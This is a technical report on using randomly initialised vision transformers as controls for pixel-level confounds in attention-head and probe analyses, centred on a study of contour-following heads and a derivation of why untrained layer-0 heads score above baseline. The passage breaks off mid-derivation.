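# Untrained Networks as Baselines for Detecting Pixel-Level Confounds in Neural Network Analysis

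## Attention heads, probes and the problem of raw pixels

An untrained baseline is a control for testing whether a neural network has learned some structure, such as which parts of a picture belong to one object. A researcher measures that structure in the trained network, then repeats the measurement on a network of the same design whose weights are still random. If the two scores agree, the trained network's score is not evidence of learning. Analysts of vision transformers, a family of image models, often use this control. In these models, the random network can score above the level that means "no effect" in its first layer, where it has done very little to the pixels.

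### From pixels to vectors

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information across patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing as little as possible of the transformer, a network first built for translating text. ViT-B/16 is their base-size model with patches 16 pixels on a side, and much later analysis work uses it or a similar model.

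ViT-B/16 divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$. Each patch in this example has 256 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, so 768 numbers. The network puts these numbers in a row and multiplies it by a matrix $E$. This linear map, called the patch embedding, outputs a vector that also has 768 entries. The two sizes match by coincidence in this model. ViT-B/32, whose patches are twice as wide, maps 3,072 pixel values to a vector of the same length.

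The embedding handles each patch alone and all patches alike, so a patch of plain blue sky gets the same vector at the top left as at the bottom right. To keep the places apart, the network adds a position vector to each patch, a different one for every place in the grid. In the original ViT these vectors are weights like any others, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that at the start they carry no information about the grid. Nothing in them marks place 15 as lying directly below place 1. After training, the vectors of nearby places resemble one another. The network also puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and gathers information for classifying the whole image. With $x^n$ for the pixel row of patch $n$, the input to the first layer is

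$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^{196}E\,] + E_{\text{pos}},$$

197 vectors in all.

Twelve layers follow. In each, the patches first exchange information through attention, and then a small feed-forward network processes every vector separately. Each step adds its output to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. This shortcut, called a skip connection, affects how far up pixel information can travel. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found that skip connections carry the content of low layers up to high ones, and that they matter more in ViTs than in the older convolutional networks.

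Each layer divides its attention among 12 parallel units, the attention heads. Twelve layers of twelve heads make 144.

Papers number layers differently, which matters for claims about the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues count from 1, while Raghu and colleagues count from 0. *Objects as Addresses* (2026), a study of how heads keep two objects of the same kind apart, counts layers from 1 and heads from 0. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), which tests what spatial information a ViT-B/16 holds at each depth, lists 13 "layers" for a 12-layer network because it includes the embedded patches before any attention. In this report, layer 0 means the first attention layer, as in Tartaglini and Lepori's *I Walk the Line* (2026), a study of heads that respond to continuous contours. ViT-B/16 therefore has layers 0 to 11, and $z_0$ is the input to layer 0.

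### What one head computes

ViTs take their attention formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Let $h_i$ be the vector of patch $i$ as it enters the head, after a normalisation step that puts all vectors on a common scale. The head has three matrices of its own and uses them to make three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i.$$

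The query $q_i$ fixes what sort of patch $i$ will read from. The key $k_j$ fixes which queries patch $j$ will match, and the value $v_j$ is the content that passes across when they do match. The head takes the dot product of the query of $i$ with every key and turns the results into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

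Here $d$ is the length of the query, 64 in ViT-B/16 (768 divided by 12 heads), and $o_i$ is the head's output for patch $i$. In this operation, called softmax, the exponentials make every weight positive and the denominator makes the weights for each patch sum to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the typical size of the dot products from growing with $d$. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and that without the correction, large values would push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the network's parameters.

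A head's attention weights sum to 1, so each weight is a share of a fixed total. A head that spread its attention evenly over 197 vectors would give each a weight of about 0.005, so a weight of 0.05 is about ten times the even share. A patch's weight can rise because that patch matches the query better or because the rest of the image matches the query worse.

Substituting the first line into the second gives a form that is useful for what comes later:

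$$q_i^\top k_j = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_j.$$

The head compares two patches by multiplying entries of one patch's vector with entries of the other's, weighted by the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$. In layer 0, each vector is only the normalised sum of the patch's embedded pixels and its position embedding.

### Probes and head scores

Researchers in this field often make two kinds of measurement on such a network. The older is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal vectors, keeping the network fixed, to see whether some property can be read from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from the vector $h$ at one layer, with $W$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. Belinkov (2021), in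 *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, writes the probe as a function $g$ from the layer's output $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, and stresses that the probe's accuracy depends on $g$ and the examples used to fit it as much as on the network.

Questions about objects concern pairs of patches, so the probe has to take two vectors. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether a probe could tell if two patches came from the same object. Their best version computes

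$$\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of the two patches and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On DINOv2-Large, a ViT trained without labels, it was right 90.2% of the time. That figure sounds better than it is. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, and a probe that always answered "different" would have scored 72.6%.

A high probe score is hard to interpret even after subtracting the trivial baseline. Alain and Bengio recall the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot hold more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Every layer of a network depends on the scene only through the pixels, so no layer contains information about the scene that the pixels lack. A probe can therefore detect only that the information is in a form a small classifier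 can use, and some properties are already in that form in the raw pixels.

The other measurement is a head score, which the researcher computes directly from the attention weights $A_{ij}$ of one head, without a classifier. An early example is attention distance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the distance from a patch to the positions it attends to, weighted by $A_{ij}$. Raghu and colleagues did the same over 5,000 images and found that the lowest layers of ViTs trained on very large datasets contain both heads that attend nearby and heads that attend across the whole image. A same-object score compares the average attention between patches of one object with the average between patches of different objects. Belinkov treats scores of this type as probes without parameters. Using them rules out the possibility that a classifier has learned the task by itself, but it is still unclear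 where the signal comes from.

*Objects as Addresses* observes that the probe of Li and colleagues and the attention head's comparison have the same algebraic form, a matrix between two patch vectors. Researchers fit the probe's matrix to object labels, while the head's matrix comes from training the ViT. Both measurements will be high for anything in the two vectors that makes the products large.

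### Matching by colour

Suppose a photograph shows a red bus on a grey road, and a head in an early layer gives more attention between two patches of the bus than between a bus patch and a road patch. Its same-object score is high, but raw pixels can produce the same pattern. If every bus pixel has the colour values (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and every road pixel has (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the cosine similarity of the raw patches, which is the dot product after scaling both lists to length 1, is 1 for two bus patches and about 0.71 for a bus patch and a road patch. The two patches from the same object therefore score higher even though the calculation uses only pixel colours and contains no representation of a bus.

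This is a pixel-level confound, meaning that the score looks like evidence of learned structure but follows from the raw pixel values. A second red bus in the picture would reveal it, because patches would match by colour across the two buses as readily as within one. Most photographs contain no second red bus, and in most of them patches of similar colour belong to the same object.

This problem is most worrying in early layers. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that attention in ViTs tends to group patches by low-level similarity rather than by object. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had annotators label 200 features in every layer of three models. They found mostly patch-sized patterns, such as colour and line, in the early layers, with objects becoming prominent later. Position can mislead just as colour can. *Objects as Addresses* reports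 that in photographs with several objects of one category, nearness alone ranks a random same-object pair above a random different-object pair 79% of the time (an AUC of .79, where .5 is guessing).

Colour matching may well be a step towards recognising objects, but a high same-object score doesn't show that the network has learned a notion of an object.

### Taking the learning away

An untrained network has random weights. If its architecture matches the trained network's, it has the same layers, heads, patch size, normalisation and position encoding. The researcher then runs the same analysis on the same images. Only what training put into the weights is missing, so any remaining score must come from the images, the architecture or the analysis. *From Edges to Depth* probes a randomly initialised ViT-B/16 on the grounds that whatever the probe recovers there reflects dataset statistics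 or artefacts of the position encoding. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of whether ViTs separate a figure from its background by shape, fitted probes to a random version of every model it tested to rule out architectural biases.

Another approach is to compare networks with different training. Li and colleagues used such a comparison to argue that sensitivity to objects is not a by-product of the architecture, because their probe gained only 3.7 points over the trivial baseline on MAE, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches. But the result depends on the test. When *Objects as Addresses* scored single heads on how well they distinguish objects of the same category, the MAE head reached an AUC of .812 on held-out images, the highest of the eight networks compared. A weak result from one trained network could mean either that the architecture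 contributes nothing or that the probe missed what was there, so an untrained network is a more direct test of the architecture's contribution.

Probes can still decode information from an untrained network. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained convolutional network for handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through the random layers. Belinkov's review cites several language studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features. Other analyses find almost nothing in untrained networks. In *Objects as Addresses*, a score computed from one head of a trained DINOv2 had an AUC of .872 and .823 on two photograph collections, but only .517 and .537 in an untrained network. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) built random versions of 79 architectures and used the dimensions they had in common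 to predict which objects people find similar. Accuracy was 0.352, compared with 0.438 for trained networks and 0.333 for guessing. An untrained network's score depends on the property and how it is measured, so researchers have to test it for each analysis.

How much the comparison can show depends on the answers to three questions. The first is which untrained network to use, since weights can be randomised in more than one way. The second is what its score means, particularly when it is above chance only in layer 0. The third is what the comparison leaves uncontrolled. For example, training could strengthen a faint random sensitivity to colour, and the trained head would then beat its untrained counterpart by a wide margin while still only matching red with red.

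## Heads that follow contours, and the untrained networks that scored in layer 0

*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, April 2026) studies how a ViT determines which patches belong to the same object, a problem psychologists call object binding. In the 1920s, Gestalt psychologists described several principles by which people group the parts of a scene. People tend to group parts that look alike (similarity) or lie close together (proximity), and to see edges that line up as a single edge (continuity). The paper tests whether ViTs use continuity to bind objects, beyond what similarity and proximity provide.

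The paper's main measurement is a head score that controls for colour and distance. Trained networks and two untrained ones were scored, and the untrained ones scored above the no-effect level only in layer 0. The paper is five pages long, according to its CVF listing for the workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026), and it discusses the untrained networks in a few lines of the appendix.

### Seven models and three sets of images

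All seven trained models are base-size ViTs with 12 layers of 12 heads. Two learned to classify labelled ImageNet photographs, one with patches 16 pixels wide and one with patches 32 pixels wide. Two are CLIP models, one with each of these patch sizes, which learned to match photographs with captions. DINO (16 pixels) and DINOv2 (14 pixels) learned without labels, by giving similar outputs for different views of the same photograph. The seventh is an MAE with 16-pixel patches.

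Most of the experiments use artificial images of blobs and curves. Each blob is a smooth closed outline drawn through points at random distances from a centre, filled with one of eleven colours and set on a background of another colour. Each curve is an open line 6 pixels thick that bends gently and never crosses itself. These images contain no texture or familiar objects, so a network cannot group the patches by recognising a dog or a bus. A third set consists of ImageNet photographs with the objects already outlined, which shows which patches lie on each object's border.

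### The continuity sensitivity index

If a head follows contours, a patch should get more of its attention when the patch continues the outline next to it. The continuity sensitivity index measures this for one head at a time:

1. Choose a patch on the border of a shape. This is the target.
2. Slide the target's piece of the image away from its original place by $t$ pixels. At $t = 0$ the outline runs through it unbroken.
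3. At each $t$, record the largest attention weight that the target receives from its neighbours.
4. Record the same quantity for a control in which the target is rotated, so that its piece of outline no longer meets the outline beside it.
5. Divide the first number by the second. If the result is below 1, set it to 1.

The score that the authors report for each head is the index at $t = 0$. With $T$ for the target, $\mathcal{N}$ for its neighbours and $A_{iT}$ for the weight that neighbour $i$ gives to the target,

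$$S(0) = \max\left(1,\; \frac{\max_{i \in \mathcal{N}} A_{iT}}{\max_{i \in \mathcal{N}} A^{\text{rot}}_{iT}}\right).$$

If the largest weight is 0.06 for the aligned patch and 0.03 for the rotated one, the head scores 2. If the weights are 0.03 and 0.04, the ratio is 0.75 and the head scores 1. A score of 1 therefore means that the largest weight for the aligned patch was equal to or smaller than the largest weight for the rotated one.

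The rotated control makes this a much better measure than a same-object score. Rotating a patch rearranges its pixels but keeps its average colour and position, so a head that matches average colour or attends to nearby patches gives both versions the same weight and scores 1. But the control does not remove all pixel information. Two neighbouring patches on a straight edge have nearly the same arrangement of pixels, and rotating one destroys the resemblance, which a head could detect without representing a contour.

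The test on photographs used only $t = 0$, because sliding a piece of a photograph leaves an unnatural break with the background. It rotated the target by 90 or 270 degrees and kept whichever rotation drew more attention from the neighbours. This makes the test stricter, since the aligned patch has to draw more attention than the stronger of the two rotations.

The authors also plotted the index against $t$ for individual heads on the blobs. They call the result a tuning curve, after the plots neuroscientists make of a cell's response as a stimulus changes. In each model, the five heads with the highest scores had the curve one would expect of a head that follows contours, and the five with the lowest scores did not. This is partly because the authors chose the top heads for their score at $t = 0$, so those heads should tend to be high there even if the scores were noisy. Noise is less likely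 to produce a smooth fall as the outline slides out of line.

### Where the high-scoring heads are

On the blobs, the highest-scoring heads are mostly in the first four layers (0 to 3). The two ImageNet classifiers have most of these heads in layers 1 and 2, and DINO has more in layer 2 than in any other layer. CLIP with 16-pixel patches has them before layer 4, while the 32-pixel version also has some in later layers. In DINOv2 and MAE, they continue through layers 4 and 5.

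The authors then checked whether the same heads score highly on different images. For each model, they correlated the 144 heads' scores on the blobs with their scores on the curves, then did the same for the other two pairs of image sets. The mean correlation was 0.664, but the individual correlations varied a good deal. The authors report p-values from about $10^{-42}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which, with 144 heads, correspond to correlations of about 0.86 and 0.29 under the usual test.

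The mean correlation of 0.664 is good evidence that the index measures a stable property of a head rather than a quirk of the blob generator, but it is weaker evidence of what that property is. When most heads score at or near 1 and a few score much higher, those few largely determine the correlation. A layer-0 head that responds to the arrangement of pixels could do so on blobs, curves and photographs, and would then raise the correlation just as a true contour head would.

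### Probes on intact and scrambled shapes

The index measures what heads attend to. To test whether the networks' internal vectors reflect continuity, Tartaglini and Lepori used the same kind of two-patch probe as Li and colleagues.

They made new images for this, each containing two identical copies of a blob or curve, 5 to 12 pixels apart. The small gap weakens proximity as a cue, since a patch of one copy can be closer to the other copy than to the far end of its own. The copies share a colour, so similarity doesn't separate them.

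The authors compared these intact images with two scrambled versions. In one, they rotated every patch containing part of an object by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, they shuffled these patches among the places the object had occupied, without rotating them. Both versions break the outline but keep the same patches in the same region. The table gives each model's highest probe accuracy at any layer, in per cent. The scrambled columns show the better of the two scrambled versions.

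| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 95.5 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

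Every model was more accurate on intact shapes than on scrambled ones, by an average of about 10 percentage points for blobs and 13 for curves. DINOv2's error on blobs was 12.8% when they were scrambled and 1.3% when they were intact. But the probes were more than 75% accurate on every scrambled set, so much of their accuracy does not depend on an unbroken outline.

The gap between intact and scrambled blobs may also overstate the role of continuity. A patch on the border of a filled blob is part blob and part background, so its own pixels show on which side the rest of the blob lies. When two blobs are only a few pixels apart, this helps identify which one the patch belongs to. Rotating the patch makes this cue misleading, so accuracy could drop even in a network that never compared one piece of outline with the next. A thin curve has no inside and so lacks this cue, yet the gap is larger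 for curves than for blobs in six of the seven models, which favours continuity as the explanation.

The depth at which the probes succeed also supports this. In DINOv2 and MAE, accuracy rises at around layers 4 and 5, where continuity heads are still present. In the ImageNet models, it peaks near layers 1 and 2, where most of their continuity heads are. If the probe could have read the answer from the embedded pixels, accuracy should have been high from the start.

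MAE scored 99.0% on blobs, but Li and colleagues got a weak result for a larger MAE on photographs. Their result was slightly below the 77.16% that a simple threshold on the distance between two patch vectors reached in DINOv2-Large. The studies used different images and model sizes, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a network can evidently carry a strong signal about coloured blobs and a weak one about objects in a cluttered room.

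### Switching the heads off

Attention patterns and probes show that a signal is present, but not that the contour heads produce it. Tartaglini and Lepori tested this by removing the heads and measuring the probes again.

For each layer, they took the five heads with the highest continuity scores up to that point in the network and replaced each head's output with its average. The head then passes on nothing specific to the image, while later layers still receive values of an ordinary size. This is called mean ablation. If $\Delta_{\text{intact}}$ is the resulting fall in probe accuracy on intact shapes and $\Delta_{\text{scrambled}}$ the fall on scrambled ones, then

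$$\text{selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{intact}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

Removing any five heads might harm a network, but a positive selectivity means the damage is worse where there is an unbroken outline to follow.

As a further control, they removed 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the continuity set. This matching is important because the high-scoring heads are in early layers, and damage to an early layer affects every layer after it. Comparing them with heads from anywhere in the network would have mixed up the effect of removing heads that follow contours with the effect of removing early heads.

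The continuity heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer of each model. This is not a demanding standard, because the random results are plotted as an interquartile range, the middle half of the 20 values, and about a quarter of random sets lie above it by definition. Over 12 independent layers, a set of heads with no special role would land above that range at least once about 97% of the time. The true chance is lower because the layers are far from independent, with the same heads staying in the top five from one layer to the next.

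The comparison might also understate the effect, because many of the models have more than five plausible continuity heads, so some of the random sets will have included a few. If all five top heads are in the same layer of 12, five heads chosen at random from that layer will include about two of them on average. Tartaglini and Lepori mention this problem, call their way of choosing heads crude, and describe the ablation results as positive but "somewhat preliminary".

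### Two untrained networks

Appendix D gives the scores of every head in every trained model, along with those of two untrained networks that have the same architecture as the two ImageNet ViTs. Both untrained networks had scores of 1 everywhere except in layer 0. Tartaglini and Lepori write that layer 0 is likely an exception because it represents pixel-level information from the image, and that the scores there are likely not due to any representational competence of the untrained networks.

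None of the 132 heads in layers 1 to 11 of any untrained network favoured the aligned patch. With these images and this index, stacking attention layers with random weights does not produce continuity heads in those layers. If a trained ImageNet classifier has high-scoring heads in layers 1 and 2, they are therefore a result of training.

Another comparison also points to learning. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) took a trained MAE and continued training one copy on 100,000 natural photographs and another on texforms, which are scrambled-looking versions of the same photographs that keep some texture and coarse form but break up the layout of objects. Both copies then filled in hidden parts of figures whose visible corners suggest an outline that isn't drawn. Agreement with the suggested outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.516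 after natural photographs and 0.263 after texforms. The copies had the same architecture, so only the training images can explain the difference, although with one network per condition it is unclear how much would change on a second run. The experiment tested the pictures an MAE produces, not the heads in its first layer.

In layer 0, however, untrained heads also had an index above 1. A high score alone therefore does not show that a trained layer-0 head learned to follow contours, because the score may have the same source as in the untrained heads. Comparing the sizes of the trained and untrained scores would help, but the authors do not discuss how high the untrained layer-0 scores were or how many of the 12 heads scored above 1.

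Their explanation is plausible, and part of it follows from the design of the index. The aligned and rotated images differ only in the pixels of the target patch, not its position, so any difference in attention has to start from those pixels. It is harder to explain why random weights would favour the aligned patch at all, partly because the floor of 1 hides every head that favoured the rotated one.

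### What the untrained comparison leaves out

Tartaglini and Lepori do not state how many times they drew random weights. If each untrained network is a single draw, its 12 layer-0 scores come from a range of unknown width. Another draw could give scores high enough to match or exceed that of a trained head that beat the first draw.

The two untrained networks exactly match the architecture of only the two ImageNet classifiers. The paper describes all its models as having highly similar architectures, which is probably good enough for the later layers, since a result of 1 head out of 132, found twice, is unlikely to depend on small details. The similarity is less reassuring for layer 0, where the patch embedding matters most, because DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches and neither untrained network did.

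The appendix reports no untrained run for the probes or the ablations. The probes need an untrained run more than the heads do, because a fitted probe can pick up pixel cues, such as the border-patch cue in the blobs, that a fixed attention head would miss. If a probe on an untrained network also did better on intact shapes than on scrambled ones, that difference would show how much of the trained network's gap comes from pixels and positions alone. Li and colleagues also compared their probe with several simpler rules, such as the distance threshold and cosine similarity, but not with an untrained network.

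Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* reports fitting 3,108 probes in 120 hours on a single type of graphics processor, covering 25 trained models and a random version of each. Probes on the random versions did much worse than probes on the trained ones, and the researchers concluded that separating figure from background has to be learned. They tested single patches, so their result cannot replace a test of continuity between two patches. Early layers are also a reason for caution even in trained networks, because probes on them did better than trivial on photographs but fell to around chance on artificial images that removed the usual cues of texture and position.

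Repeating the ablations on an untrained network would be less informative, because there is little to remove if the network has no continuity heads after layer 0. One could remove its highest-scoring layer-0 heads and check whether the probes perform worse, which would at least test whether a pixel-level signal can produce positive selectivity.

### Leaving out layer 0

The central finding would still hold without the trained models' layer-0 scores, since the ImageNet classifiers have most of their high-scoring heads in layers 1 and 2, DINO has its largest group in layer 2, and DINOv2 and MAE have some in layers 4 and 5. The claim that these heads cluster in the first four layers would need a recount over layers 1 to 3. The recount could matter most for CLIP with 16-pixel patches, because the authors report only that its high-scoring heads come before layer 4.

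The correlation across image sets would need recalculating over 132 heads, which would take minutes because the scores already exist. The correlation might go down if layer-0 heads were among the highest scorers in all three sets, or it might hardly change.

The gap between intact and scrambled shapes would not change, because the probes do not use the index. The ablation results are less secure. For a probe at layer 0, all five ablated heads must come from layer 0, and the sets for deeper probes may still include some layer-0 heads. The random sets are matched by layer, so they include as many layer-0 heads as the continuity set does, and general damage to the first layer can't explain a difference between them. But the layer-0 heads that respond to pixel arrangement would all be in the continuity set. A cleaner experiment would choose the five heads from layer 1 onwards.

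Discarding layer 0 could also remove real effects. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, studied BEiT, a ViT that learned to predict the content of hidden patches. They showed it a black dart, a four-sided shape with a notch, and hid the notch. BEiT usually completed the shape as a triangle. When they scaled the output of one layer-0 head down to 0.3 times its normal size, BEiT's predictions moved towards keeping the notch. The head's direct effect towards a triangle was weak, so they suggest that it introduces an early bias which later layers build on.

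This experiment shows that a layer-0 head can affect how a trained network completes a shape, but not that the head represents shape, because later layers could just as well build on a simple comparison of pixels. Similarly, Tartaglini and Lepori's models may depend on their layer-0 heads even if those heads' continuity scores come from the pixels.

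## Why an untrained first layer responds to pixels

A random patch embedding approximately preserves the pixel distance between two patches, and a random attention head gives different weights to patches whose vectors differ. Together, these effects are enough to change the continuity index in layer 0. Tartaglini and Lepori attribute their untrained layer-0 scores to pixel information but give no derivation, so the calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

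*ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) maps how much attention one patch of a photograph gives to all the others in an untrained attention layer. The shapes in the photograph are easy to see in the map. When the researchers set the query and key matrices to zero, so that attention depended only on position, the shapes disappeared, so they must have come from the comparison of queries with keys. The map does not show how large this effect is, because it covers only one photograph and a colour scale can make tiny differences visible.

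### A random patch embedding keeps distances

Take two patches with pixel rows $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 768 numbers long, and let the entries of the embedding matrix $E$ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Each entry of $(x_1 - x_2)E$ is a random weighted sum of the pixel differences, with variance $s^2\|x_1-x_2\|^2$. The squared distance between the embedded patches adds up 768 such entries squared, so on average it is

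$$\|x_1E - x_2E\|^2 \approx 768\, s^2\, \|x_1-x_2\|^2.$$

The factor $768\,s^2$ is the same for every pair of patches. If one pair is twice as far apart as another in pixel values, it therefore stays about twice as far apart after the embedding.

A sum of 768 independent squared normal variables has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/768}$, or about 5%. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and the largest error in squared distance among them should typically be only about 20%. This is an instance of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about random maps that approximately preserve all the distances in a set of points. The error depends on the length of the output, not the input. In ViT-B/32, the embedding maps 3,072 pixel values to 768 numbers, so it must lose some information, but the error in any one squared distance is still about 5%.

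The network then adds the position vectors, which are small in an untrained network. *vision transformer*, a model implementation on GitHub, draws their entries with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the embedding weights have the same standard deviation and the pixel values have been rescaled to a typical size of 1, the embedded pixels' entries are about $0.02 \times \sqrt{768} = 0.55$, nearly 28 times larger. An untrained layer 0 therefore receives almost pure pixel information.

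### A random head scores two versions of a patch differently

Let $h_i$ be the normalised vector of a neighbour, and let $h_T$ and $h_T'$ be the vectors of the target patch when it is aligned and when it is rotated. The head's scores for the two versions differ by

$$D = \frac{h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K (h_T - h_T')}{\sqrt d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} (W_Q h_i)_r \,\bigl(W_K (h_T - h_T')\bigr)_r .$$

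Give the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, all independent. Each term of the sum multiplies two independent random numbers, one with variance $s^2\|h_i\|^2$ and the other with variance $s^2\|h_T-h_T'\|^2$. Both have mean 0, so their product has mean 0 too, and its variance is the product of the two variances. The sum has $d$ terms, and dividing by $\sqrt d$ divides the variance by $d$, which leaves

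$$\mathbb{E}[D] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(D) = s^4\, \|h_i\|^2\, \|h_T-h_T'\|^2 .$$

The same result follows from a formula in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025), which presents a theory of how signals travel through transformers with random weights. The formula gives the covariance of any two attention scores over random query and key matrices, and the variance of the difference between two scores follows directly from it.

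The variance grows with the squared distance between the two versions of the patch, and the embedding keeps that distance proportional to the pixel distance. If rotation changes the pixels, a random head will almost always give the two versions different scores.

The mean of zero is just as important. Over many random heads, half will favour the aligned patch and half the rotated one, however closely the aligned patch resembles its neighbour. Trained heads tend to differ. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) examined a small ViT trained on ImageNet and found that in many heads the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ had clearly positive entries along its diagonal, a pattern that tended to fade with depth. A positive diagonal raises the score of any two vectors that resemble each other. An early trained head with this pattern could therefore favour an aligned patch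 on average because its pixels look like the neighbour's, whereas an untrained head can favour it only by chance.

In layer 0, no information has yet passed between patches, so changing the target patch leaves its neighbour's vector the same. The change therefore alters only one of the 197 terms in the denominator of the neighbour's softmax. Because the softmax exponentiates each score, a score difference of $D$ between two versions of the target makes the ratio of their attention weights very nearly $e^D$.

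### How large the effect is

Normalisation gives each vector a squared length of 768. Suppose that the squared distance between the aligned and rotated vectors is also 768, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, and let $s = 0.02$. The standard deviation of $D$ is then

$$0.02^2 \times \sqrt{768} \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.31,$$

and $e^{0.31}$ is about 1.36. In roughly two thirds of random heads the rotation changes the attention weight by a factor of up to 1.36, in one direction or the other. In the remaining third it changes by more.

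The value 0.02 matches common practice. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists it as the default standard deviation for initialising all weight matrices in a ViT with a width of 768, 12 layers, 12 heads and 16-pixel patches, which is the shape of ViT-B/16. The ViT initialiser in the software library Towhee has the same default, with a separate option meant to reproduce a different implementation.

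The standard deviation of $D$ grows with $s^2$, so the result is sensitive to the spread of the untrained weights, which Tartaglini and Lepori do not report. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard scheme in which the variance of a weight is one divided by a dimension of the network. If that dimension is 768, $s$ is 0.036, the standard deviation of $D$ rises from 0.31 to 1, and a typical factor rises from 1.36 to 2.7.

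The value of $s$ affects how untrained scores compare with trained ones. Tartaglini and Lepori illustrate the index with a score of 8. On a single pair of patches, a random head with $s = 0.02$ would have to deviate by nearly seven standard deviations to reach 8, which in practice never happens. With $s = 0.036$, about 2% of random heads would reach it.

Attention in an untrained transformer is close to uniform, as the theory commonly claims, even though these ratios look large. With $s = 0.02$, a head spreads its attention about as widely as if it read equally from 179 of the 197 vectors. An equal share of attention is about 0.005, and a 36% increase raises it to about 0.007. This would barely change the head's output, but the index reflects the full 36% because it divides one small weight by another.

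### Why the rotated control leaves this in

Rotating a patch rearranges its pixel values without changing them, so the pixel row keeps the same length. But the patch embedding has a separate weight for each position in the patch, so rotation pairs the pixel values with different weights and the patch gets a different vector.

If the left half of a patch is white and the right half is mid-grey, a quarter turn moves the white half to the top or bottom. Half of the white area then overlaps with the white area of the original. On a scale where white is 1, mid-grey is 0 and black is −1, the cosine similarity between the two versions is therefore exactly 0.5, which is the case worked out above. The table gives the result for other pairs of colours, with $s = 0.02$. The last column averages the attention ratio after raising every value below 1 to 1.

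| Left half / right half | Cosine similarity after a quarter turn | Standard deviation of $D$ | Typical factor | Average ratio with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White / white | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White / light grey (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| White / mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| White / black | 0 | 0.43 | 1.54 | 1.23 |

Rotating a patch of one flat colour changes nothing, so such a patch gives no effect. But the index uses only patches on the border of a shape, which rotation changes most. The effect also grows with the contrast between the shape and its background. The blob images combine colours at random, including black and white, so their contrast varies widely. If pixels are the source of the untrained layer-0 scores, those scores should be higher for a white blob on black than for an orange blob on red. The existing images would be enough to check this.

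The thin curves may have the same problem. A straight line 6 pixels thick through the middle of a 16-pixel patch covers 96 of its 256 pixels. Rotating it a quarter turn about the centre changes 120 pixels, or 47% of the patch, compared with 50% for a half-filled patch. In a 32-pixel patch, rotating a line of the same thickness changes only about 30% of the pixels. If the colours are comparable, untrained scores should therefore drop more from blobs to curves in the 32-pixel network than in the 16-pixel network.

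### What the floor of 1 does

The floor keeps the ratios of random heads from averaging about 1, even though half of these heads favour the rotated patch in any given comparison. How it does this depends on when it is applied.

Suppose first that the researchers floor the ratio for each image and then average over images. The ratio $e^D$ has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $D$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the average of the floored ratio is

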